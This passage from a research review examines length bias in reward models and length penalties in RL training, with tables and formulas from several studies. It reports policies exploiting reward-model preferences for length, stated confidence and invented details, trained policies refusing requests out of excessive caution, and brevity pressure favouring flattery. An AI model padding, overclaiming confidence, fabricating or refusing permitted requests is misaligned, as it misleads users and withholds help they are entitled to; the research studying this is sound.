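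The average in the last column is fairer, since always picking the longer answer scores only 50% on it. By this measure, balancing and ODIN left the reward model about as good at telling answers apart as before. They removed a preference for longer answers that had helped it match the labels. The labels don't show whether longer answers in WebGPT win because they are better or because of length bias. In the first case, the preference was useful and removing it was an overcorrection, while in the second, users lose nothing from the drop in accuracy.

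Small differences in the table also deserve little weight, because its columns are slightly inconsistent. The accuracy and failure rates imply that length-sensitive pairs make up 59% of the test for the uncorrected model but 50% for ODIN, although both models were presumably tested on the same pairs.

Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets and with two other base models:

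| Accuracy on labels | Uncorrected | Balanced pairs | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B as base model | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna 13B as base model | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

The adaptive model beat balancing and ODIN every time, but it beat the uncorrected model only on WebGPT and the dialogues. Removing more length dependence also did not always reduce accuracy more. On the dialogues, ODIN cut the correlation with length from 0.66 to 0.23 and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. With Vicuna 13B, it cut the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.23 but lost 4.6 points, so something other than removing credit for length must have hurt accuracy there.

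The team also tested whether the adaptive model relies on length where people do, using questions about academia, cooking, baking and the law. They measured each model's accuracy after lengthening the chosen answers and shortening the rejected ones, then after doing the reverse, and took the absolute difference as the effect of length. The effect was large in every category for the uncorrected model and small for ODIN. For the adaptive model, it roughly followed the correlation between human ratings and length. The test covered only four categories, and because the measure drops the sign, it can't distinguish a reward model that favours short answers from one that favours long ones.

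### What the policies wrote

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected rewards, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Reward model used in training | Average tokens | All questions | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
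| None (starting model) | 198 | 16 / 34 / 50 | 12 / 36 / 52 | 20 / 32 / 48 |
| Balanced pairs | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 | 20 / 24 / 56 | 30 / 36 / 34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 | 26 / 34 / 40 | 30 / 48 / 22 |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 34 / 40 / 26 |

The policy trained on balanced pairs is the most likely case of overcorrection. Its answers were less than half as long as the uncorrected policy's and much shorter than the starting model's, and it lost most heavily on questions where people had chosen the longer of two earlier answers. GPT-4o may have favoured longer answers, but that can't explain all the results in the table. ODIN's policy did far better than the starting model with answers that were only slightly longer, and the adaptive policy won more often than it lost with answers 33 tokens shorter.

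The sample was probably small. Every percentage for the two groups is an even number, which suggests 50 questions in each. If so, the adaptive policy had 37 wins and 28 losses, and a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in three. ODIN's 28 wins and 31 losses would be nearly even. The balanced policy's 25 wins and 45 losses would be much harder to explain by chance.

### Balanced labels and mismatched answers

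Singhal and colleagues had already seen balancing reduce accuracy in 2023. They tried three changes to the reward model's training data. The first balanced the pairs by length. The second kept only about half of the pairs, chosen because an earlier reward model had been unsure of them. The third, which they call random pairing, added pairs in which an answer the labellers had rejected is marked as better than a good answer to a different question.

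The table gives accuracy on the labels, followed by the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Only uncertain pairs | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

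On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance and less accurate than always picking the longer answer, which is right 55.7% of the time. Lost credit for completeness could explain some of this, but a simpler explanation is that these reward models seem to have learned little besides length, so they had little left to use after balancing. In Bu and colleagues' later test on the same dataset, a balanced model built on Vicuna reached 59.1%, so the damage evidently depends on what else the reward model has learned.

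Balancing failed differently in the RLCD column, where it lost seven points but hardly changed the correlation, so the loss can't have come from ignoring length. Balancing also requires discarding data, here at least a quarter of the pairs, because the longer answer won 63.1% of all pairs.

Random pairing roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and cut it by about a third on the other two datasets, without any loss of accuracy. It makes no assumption about how long a good answer should be. It trains the reward model to score answers on whether they fit the question, so the model can use something besides length. For the blood-thinner question, a pair of this kind would rank answer A above a good answer about garlic, which would not penalise the ibuprofen warning in B. Random pairing may also slightly penalise length, because the off-topic answer is one that labellers had chosen, and chosen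 answers tend to be a little longer.

A reward model's accuracy on the labels can be a poor guide to how good the resulting policy's answers are. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared each new policy with one trained on the unchanged data. The balanced Stack Exchange policy won 57% of the time with answers of 148 tokens against 257, even though its reward model was eight points less accurate. On RLCD, the policy trained with random pairs won 44% of the time, even though its reward model was as accurate as the original. So the drop in label accuracy that makes up most of the case against balancing and ODIN need not mean worse answers.

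### Long correct answers against wrong ones

School mathematics avoids the trouble with labels because a solution is either right or wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length or more, adding explanation and context but keeping the same answer. These rewrites averaged 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the original or the longer rewrite.

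The team tested the older DeBERTa model and four newer reward models, three from the company Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI. The arrows in the table show the effect of a correction that removes a "length direction" from inside the reward model. RewardBench 2, in the last column, is a general test of reward models.

| Reward model | Correct solution of ordinary length beats the wrong one | Long correct solution beats the wrong one | RewardBench 2 |
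|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 89.4% → 89.5% |

All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. So on at least a quarter of the problems, the ordinary correct solution scored above the wrong one but the long correct solution did not. The team attributes this to training data that developers had curated to discourage verbosity.

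This is good evidence of overcorrection, since a right answer should not score lower than a wrong one for being wordy. It is weaker evidence about completeness, because the long solutions resemble answer C more than answer B. They explain more, which might help a pupil, but the short solution already had everything needed for the result. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes nearly 500 words may also make a mistake in the extra steps, and a careful grader should mark that down.

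### Removing a length direction

Before a reward model gives its score, it turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the vector h. The team calculated the average h for long correct solutions and for ordinary correct solutions to a set of problems, and subtracted one from the other. Scaled to length one, this difference is the direction p. They then removed whatever part of h points along p:

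$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

In a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights v, the new score is

$$r' = r - (v^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The first bracket measures how much verbosity raises or lowers the reward model's score, and the second measures how verbose the answer appears to the model. The correction therefore takes points from long answers if the model rewards verbosity, as DeBERTa does, and gives points back if the model penalises it. The developer can use the same procedure for both errors without knowing beforehand which one a reward model makes.

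It closed most of the gap for the AllenAI model and the two Qwen-based ones. For DeBERTa, it removed nearly all the apparent skill, which had been a preference for long text. It hardly helped the Llama-based Skywork model, perhaps because something other than length, such as errors in the rewrites, lowered that model's scores for the long solutions.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues call this non-inferior, but their test could only rule out a loss of more than five points, and the AllenAI model lost almost two. The direction removed to correct length bias may also carry useful information. If a reward model represents thorough explanation and wordiness in similar ways, removing the signal for wordiness also removes some of the signal for thoroughness. Lamparth and colleagues cite a related finding by Beigi and colleagues,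 in which tricks that exploit length bias and tricks that exploit a liking for flattery occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal space.

As in the invented garlic example, the pooled correlation between score and length hid a penalty on length. Over all the answers in RewardBench 2, this correlation was positive for every newer model, including the Llama-based Skywork model (0.27) and the AllenAI model (0.37), which penalised long solutions most. A developer who relied on the 0.37 would probably add a further penalty on length and make the AllenAI model's overcorrection worse. Removing the direction raised this correlation to 0.44, while accuracy on the long solutions rose by 19 points.

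Positive correlations of this size are easy to find. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports one of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model ranked the longest answer first for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* infers that length is not the main influence on the scores, which seems right. But the figures would be consistent with the reward model giving length too much weight, too little, or the right amount.

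### Open-ended answers

Results from mathematics may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained policies with a reward model on different mixtures of prompts. Answers to mathematics problems stayed close to the starting model's 466 tokens in every case. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the starting model averaged 668 tokens, while the trained policies ranged from 400 after training on mathematics to 729 after training on chat.

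In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tested a correction on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes chat. For each prompt, RM-Bench presents a correct and an incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown formatting. Pairing correct and incorrect answers across styles shows whether a reward model still picks the correct answer when style favours the incorrect one.

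Their correction keeps all the training data and changes how much each pair counts. For each of 74,508 preference pairs, they estimated how a little more weight on it would change the reward model's errors on three groups of RM-Bench comparisons, depending on whether the correct answer has the richer style, the same style or the plainer one. These estimates form a matrix χ. They then solved for the smallest change in the weights that would shift the errors in a chosen direction dμ:

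$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j, \qquad d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$$

Here ρⱼ is the new weight of pair j, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix, and α sets the strength. The target deliberately asks for more error where style helps and less where it misleads. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the labels. They retrained a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B with the new weights, five times over, and averaged the accuracies:

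| Part of RM-Bench | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Correct answer has the plainer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Sensitive requests that deserve an answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| All domains | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

In chat, the correction looks like a success. The 25 points lost in the first column don't prove overcorrection, because the model had been getting many of those answers right by relying on style. Accuracy is now the same whether style favours the right or the wrong answer, and the average of the two outer columns rose from 60% to 66%. But the team used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, which makes the method look better than it is. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which the team also used when choosing the settings, fell from 77.4%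 to 76.0%.

The second row is the case described at the start, where the correct answer helps the user and the incorrect one is a refusal. Accuracy fell by 44 points, to about chance, when the helpful answer was detailed and the refusal short, and by 17 points even when the styles matched. A helpful answer has to be longer than a refusal, so the extra length is content-bearing, and the corrected reward model stopped rewarding it.

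Wang, Donoway and Murfet had expected some trouble of this kind, because a correction that gives less weight to pairs whose preferred answer is long also weakens the training signal that favours helping over refusing. They traced most of the collapse to 2,112 training pairs, about 3% of the data, in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this in a further experiment. So a correction can look harmless on average and still remove the reward for complete answers to one kind of request.

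They also tried weighting the pairs by length alone. This overcorrected, making the reward model more accurate when the correct answer had the plainer style than when it had the richer one, and it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more. A finer target that treated each domain separately raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered it on RewardBench 2 by 4.3.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human judgments, which allows for cases where the longer answer deserves to be preferred. They had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answers in training pairs, then trained reward models to keep preferring the chosen ones. On their 100 open-ended questions, the models' disagreement with the human majority about length fell by 3.4 points, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. The gain is small, and the results show no sign of overcorrection.

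The same treatment did overcorrect two other features. Disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery somewhat weaker, so there was no excess to remove. The treatment would presumably also overcorrect a reward model whose preference for length already matched its users'.

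Lengthening the rejected answer is also risky. If A were the rejected answer to the medicine question and GPT-4o lengthened it by adding the ibuprofen warning, the pair would teach the reward model to penalise the warning. The team's answer about exercise, described earlier, gained new advice when it was lengthened.

*One Bias After Another* has the same problem. For a best-of-N test on AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers fitted a new length direction, because the one from mathematics might not suit open-ended answers. They had a model write 64 answers to each prompt and compared the two longest with the two shortest. The long and short solutions in the mathematics test at least reached the same result, but these answers can differ in content as well as length. Among 64 replies about a blood thinner, the longest are also the most likely to warn about ibuprofen, so removing the length direction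 could also remove part of the credit for that warning.

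## When does pressure to be brief make a trained model worse?

Pressure to be brief makes a policy worse when the easiest way to save words is to drop something the answer needed. A policy that pads its answers can shorten them with little loss, but one with little padding left has to cut content, expressions of uncertainty or reasoning steps. The very short answers from Bu and colleagues' balanced policy suggested that this can happen, although that experiment measured only a judge's preferences. Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether their penalised policies gave correct answers.

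### Fewer words, more wrong answers

The team trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on prompts from UltraFeedback with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model wrote a group of four answers, which an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored. The update then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The team subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every hundred tokens, with 0 as the control. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps.

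Afterwards they measured answer length on new prompts and accuracy on two sets of 1,000 questions, one from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and one from TriviaQA, which has factual questions without options. On TriviaQA, the policy gave one answer and a probability that it was right. The table shows averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
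|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Right answers rank above wrong ones in confidence | 71% | 72% (71–74) | 71% (67–74) | 65% (62–69) |
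| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, calculated over ten bands of confidence. The row below gives the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 50% would mean that stated confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart. Scaling down every stated confidence would not improve this second measure, because the answers would stay in the same order of confidence.

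With the stronger penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without one, and TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. The unpenalised runs stayed close to the starting model, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop, rather than reinforcement learning in general. MMLU accuracy held steady, perhaps because recognising the right option is easier than coming up with an answer.

The size of the loss is uncertain, as the interval around 41% runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling error on 1,000 questions would account for only about three points on either side, so most of the width must come from differences between the four runs. Some runs therefore probably lost far more accuracy than others. The weaker penalty's results are in the same direction, but their intervals overlap with those of the unpenalised runs.

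Lamparth and colleagues think the length penalty shifted the training pressure from length to expressed confidence. Models can write more when they are unsure, because they hedge and elaborate, so a length penalty discourages hedging. They also cite evidence that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it states higher confidence, and can rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. A policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more could therefore still raise it by sounding sure. They call this bias substitution, and distinguish it from overcorrection because a second bias replaces the first.

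This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the stronger penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points and higher confidence for only 4, and sounding surer does not by itself change a policy's answers. The trivia answers need only a few words, so the penalty can't simply have lowered accuracy by cutting facts from them.

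The policy may have learned to make things up. In an audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that the same reward model gave higher scores for invented supporting details and for a fabricated quotation from a named official. A penalised policy might rely more on such fabrications, but neither team tested this. Or the policy may have declined to answer more often, which Lamparth and colleagues consider unlikely but did not measure.

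The experiment also did not test directly whether confidence mattered more to the reward once the policy had changed. It used one small policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and one judge to grade the trivia answers, so it shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage, but not how often that happens.

### Penalties that stopped the training

Singhal and colleagues had tried several ways of keeping answers short in 2023. Their length penalty adapted to the spread of the rewards:

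$$r'(y) = r(y) + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here N is a length that answers should not exceed, and σ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. The added term therefore gives an answer of N tokens one standard deviation less reward than an empty answer. The team also tried rescaling the rewards by their recent mean and spread, tripling the KL penalty, and leaving long answers out of the updates. The table shows average answer lengths in tokens, and win rates against the policy from standard training as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

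| Change to the training | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Triple KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Long answers left out | 127 tokens, 48% | Failed | Failed |
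| Starting model, for comparison | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. Variants that penalised only tokens beyond a threshold failed in similar ways, and stricter versions generally did worse. The team sees this as further evidence that the policies had mainly been learning to write longer answers. That explanation fits WebGPT better than Stack Exchange, where about half of the reward gain had come at constant length.

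Only one length penalty trained successfully. It cut RLCD answers by 22 tokens, and the resulting policy lost significantly to standard training. Shorter answers can't fully explain losses of this size, because the RLCD policy trained with triple the KL penalty gave slightly longer answers than the standard policy and still won only 43% of the time against it. The larger KL penalty also limited how much the policy learned from the reward model, and the length penalty may have done the same.

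On WebGPT, two of the changes removed about 100 tokens per answer, and the win rate did not fall significantly. Standard training had more than doubled the length of these answers, so there was probably a lot of padding to remove. One change rescaled all rewards alike and the other only stopped encouraging very long answers, so neither penalised the policy for each token.

A later test of Singhal and colleagues' penalty found a different problem. As Lamparth and colleagues describe it, Miao and colleagues (2025) used a fixed penalty with policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters built on Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek, and with a different reward model. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. The policies had begun to refuse requests out of excessive caution, which a length penalty does not discourage. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not compare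 the refusal rate with that of an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may have failed to prevent the refusals rather than caused them.

### When the penalty falls on the reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and the user may never see it. Sentences in the answer are useful if they tell the reader something, but the hidden reasoning only has to help the model get the answer right, however tedious it would be to read. Developers penalise long reasoning mostly to save computation, and a reward for correct answers is supposed to keep the model from dropping steps it needs.

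That protection fails if the penalty is too high. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a run in which Llama 3.2 1B received one point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points per token. After 50 training steps, its responses to school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward implied by these figures was

$$0.539 - 0.005 \times 78.4 = 0.147 \quad\text{before, and}\quad 0.356 - 0.005 \times 29.4 = 0.209 \quad\text{after.}$$

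The policy learned the behaviour that the reward favoured. With this length penalty, cutting 20 tokens increases the reward as long as accuracy falls by less than ten points. A better optimiser would therefore have reached the same bad result sooner.

Much weaker penalties can have a similar effect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps. In two runs, only correct answers earned a bonus for brevity, of up to 0.3 points. In three others, length also affected the reward for wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. All three collapsed, as did one of the first two.

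The next table sorts some of the measurements by the number of tokens, regardless of when in training they were made.

| Mean tokens | Accuracy | Weight on wrong answers' length | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,553 | 88.8% | – | 0 |
| 2,912 | 87.6% | 0.10 | 600 |
| 2,778 | 87.8% | 0 (second run) | 400 |
| 2,255 | 84.4% | 0 (first run) | 1,200 |
| 1,823 | 83.8% | 0.05 | 600 |
| 1,634 | 80.6% | 0 (second run) | 600 |
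| 1,005 | 65.4% | 0.01 | 800 |
| 591 | 59.6% | 0 (second run) | 1,200 |

Halving the number of tokens lowered accuracy by about a point, which is within the noise of a 500-problem test. Below roughly 1,800 tokens, accuracy fell quickly, whichever reward the team had used. The pressure to be brief would therefore have looked like a clear success early in training, before it made the model worse.

### Why a tiny penalty can be enough

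Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the way GRPO compares answers. Each answer's advantage, which determines the direction and strength of its update, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose a wrong answer loses 0.01 points per thousand tokens, and both answers in a group of two are wrong, one with 900 tokens and the other with 1,100. They score −0.009 and −0.011. The average is −0.010 and s is 0.001, so the advantages are +1 and −1. That is as large as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one in such a group. With a penalty ten times as high, the advantages would be the same, because the size of the penalty cancels out.

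When a group contains both right and wrong answers, s is much larger and a small length penalty hardly matters. The penalty therefore has its full effect on problems that the policy gets wrong every time, which are likely to be the hardest ones, where it may need to reason for longer. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting updates as explosive, but in this example the advantages never exceed 1. The problem is that they don't shrink when the answers barely differ in length.

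The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than the arithmetic is. Two of the five runs put no length pressure on wrong answers, and the only run that didn't collapse was one of them. If that pressure made no difference and four runs were going to collapse anyway, this would still happen 40% of the time. The run that didn't collapse had also lost four points from its peak by the end, so it might have collapsed with more training.

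The reward formula that the paper gives for the three runs with a weight on wrong answers also conflicts with the explanation. It deducts the most from *short* wrong answers and nothing from those at the token limit, while the explanation assumes that longer wrong answers lose more. If the runs followed the formula, pressure to shorten wrong answers cannot have caused their collapse, and the brevity bonus for correct answers is the more likely cause. However, Lee and colleagues also tested a reward that penalises every answer for its length, and they report that continuous penalties on wrong answers consistently led to collapse.

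Responses can become extremely short even without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO with a reward for the final result drove responses almost to zero length. When the researchers instead rewarded good reasoning steps but left out their length penalty, responses grew out of control. Length stayed stable only when they combined the reasoning reward with the penalty. To show that a length penalty caused short reasoning, a developer therefore needs a control run without the penalty, like the one in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

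### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the length penalty only to correct answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite it for the finding that a penalty which is always on makes reasoning collapse. Reasoning tends to lengthen during training as the policy explores, for example by trying another approach or going back a step, and an early penalty discourages this before it has improved performance. Yuan and colleagues' method cut the response length, averaged over training steps, by 40% on logic problems and raised performance by 14 points. On mathematics it cut the length by 33% without a loss in performance.

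Lee and colleagues' collapsed run shows that limiting the penalty to correct answers isn't always enough. Their own method also tracks the current length of correct answers and reduces the pressure when accuracy drops. It used 62% fewer tokens on the 500-problem test, with accuracy comparable to the starting model's. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) also adjusts the penalty to the model's performance. It more than halved token use at comparable accuracy and avoided the collapse that occurred with a fixed penalty. *LEASH* (2026) raises the penalty when responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they fall short. It reports 60% shorter reasoning with competitive performance. Lowering the penalty protects against a runaway decline in length, but the developer still has to choose a target that leaves room for the necessary steps.

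The right target depends on the problem. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives two reasons why simple length penalties often reduce performance, one of which is that the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), giving every step the same fixed penalty severely hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps did much better. Varying the penalty from step to step reached the same average accuracy with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

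Another solution is to compare each response with others to the same prompt. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a reward by Arora and Zanette that does this:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the correct responses to prompt x, and σ again maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A correct 4,000-token solution is therefore penalised no more than a correct 400-token one if each is of average length for its problem. With α below 1, every correct response also scores higher than a wrong one. In the run with Llama 3.2 1B, which lacked this safeguard, a correct answer of more than 200 tokens scored below zero.

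*DLER* (2025) disputes that the design of the penalty matters most. Its developers cut off reasoning at a maximum length, improved the optimisation, and reported better accuracy at a given length than earlier methods with more complicated penalties. They attribute the earlier methods' loss of accuracy to poor optimisation. This partly fits Lee and colleagues' account, since GRPO's normalisation is part of the optimiser. But a better optimiser cannot fix a reward that is higher for short wrong answers than for long correct ones. In *DLER*, training on a small dataset still reduced accuracy on some tasks, while making responses 55% shorter. The developers recovered the accuracy by merging the new weights selectively into the old model, and the reduction in length fell to 47%.

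Nearly all of these results come from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers. On such tasks, omitting a necessary step often makes the final answer wrong, which lowers the reward. But when a medical answer omits a warning, the reward drops only if the reward model detects the omission.

### Brevity in the visible answer

A length penalty can also encourage longer reasoning. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) tracked the lengths of reasoning and answers separately during training on general tasks. Without a penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same, and the researchers concluded that the policy was exploiting a preference for long responses. With the penalty, both parts grew, and the answers ended up shorter than without it.

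Pressure to be brief need not make a model worse when the task needs very few words. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made a binary judgment about stories. A length penalty cut its average output from 115 tokens to 17, and accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. The researchers expect a penalty to be harder to balance for long-form writing, where the text itself is the product.

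Too much pressure to be brief can make a policy's replies worse in different ways, depending on the request. The policy could leave out the ibuprofen warning when answering the question about the blood thinner, as answer A does. It could describe an interaction as harmless where it used to express uncertainty. For a question about what dose to take, it might give a number without the steps that would let the user check it, or only refer the user to a pharmacist. All of these replies are shorter, so a developer who tracks only the average length would mistake them for progress.

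The length of a model's reasoning is an unreliable sign of its quality. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, notes that a short chain of reasoning may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A long chain may be repetitive, or it may contain an inference that the suggestion depends on. A uniform length penalty treats the two short cases alike, and under continued pressure the model stopped reasoning altogether. Rewarding an exact length isn't safe either, because a model can fill the remaining space with repetition. The report recommends a one-sided limit, which discourages more reasoning than the request needs but gives no reward just for using less.

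Shorter reasoning may have one benefit besides lower cost. A LessWrong forum post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, describes training Qwen3 4B and Nemotron Nano 8B on mathematics with a length penalty. Laziness and shortcuts became more common. But when the researchers added hints to exam questions, the trained models' reasoning reflected their use of the hints more faithfully, and the models were more likely to admit using them when asked. The improvement persisted among responses of equal length, and the researchers do not yet know why.

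A length penalty could also favour flattery over an honest objection, because agreeing with the user can take fewer words. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to descriptions of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. In their training experiment, however, models trained with the penalty did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user pushed back. The starting model already did so 65% of the time, which left less room for the penalty to increase the rate.

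## Can answers be compared as if they had the same length?

Developers who train a model to write more briefly usually check whether its answers are still good by having a judge compare them with another model's. If the judge favours length, the briefer model is at a disadvantage. Researchers have therefore tried to compare answers as if they were equally long, by removing the effect of length statistically, pairing answers of similar length, or telling models how long an answer may be. Only the last method shows what a model would write at a given length.

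### Setting the length difference to zero

On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\frac{|z_m| - |z_b|}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

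The difference θ_m − θ_b is the general strength of model m relative to the baseline b. In the middle term, |z_m| and |z_b| are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. Because tanh levels off, an extra hundred words matters less when the gap in length is already large. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ of each instruction x.

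To get the length-controlled win rate, the team sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Take an instruction of average difficulty, for which the last term is zero. Suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.84, φ is 1.1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Since tanh(−1) is −0.76, the length term is also −0.84. The sum is −1.68, which gives the model a 16% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.84 and the chance is 30%.

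These parameters are invented, but they roughly reproduce the published result for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2% after the adjustment. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline. A fine-tuned Mistral model that submitted the best of 16 answers averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. That win rate was more than twice GPT-4's before the adjustment and about the same after it.

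### Agreement with people and resistance to gaming

Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). If removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts brings them closer to the Arena's votes, the judge probably overvalued length relative to the voters. But the voters weren't comparing answers of equal length, so their votes don't show which model is better at equal length.

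The adjustment also makes the benchmark harder to game. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer either in as much detail as possible or briefly without leaving out necessary information. Each cell gives the win rates for concise, ordinary and detailed answers.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23% / 50% / 64% | 42% / 50% / 52% |
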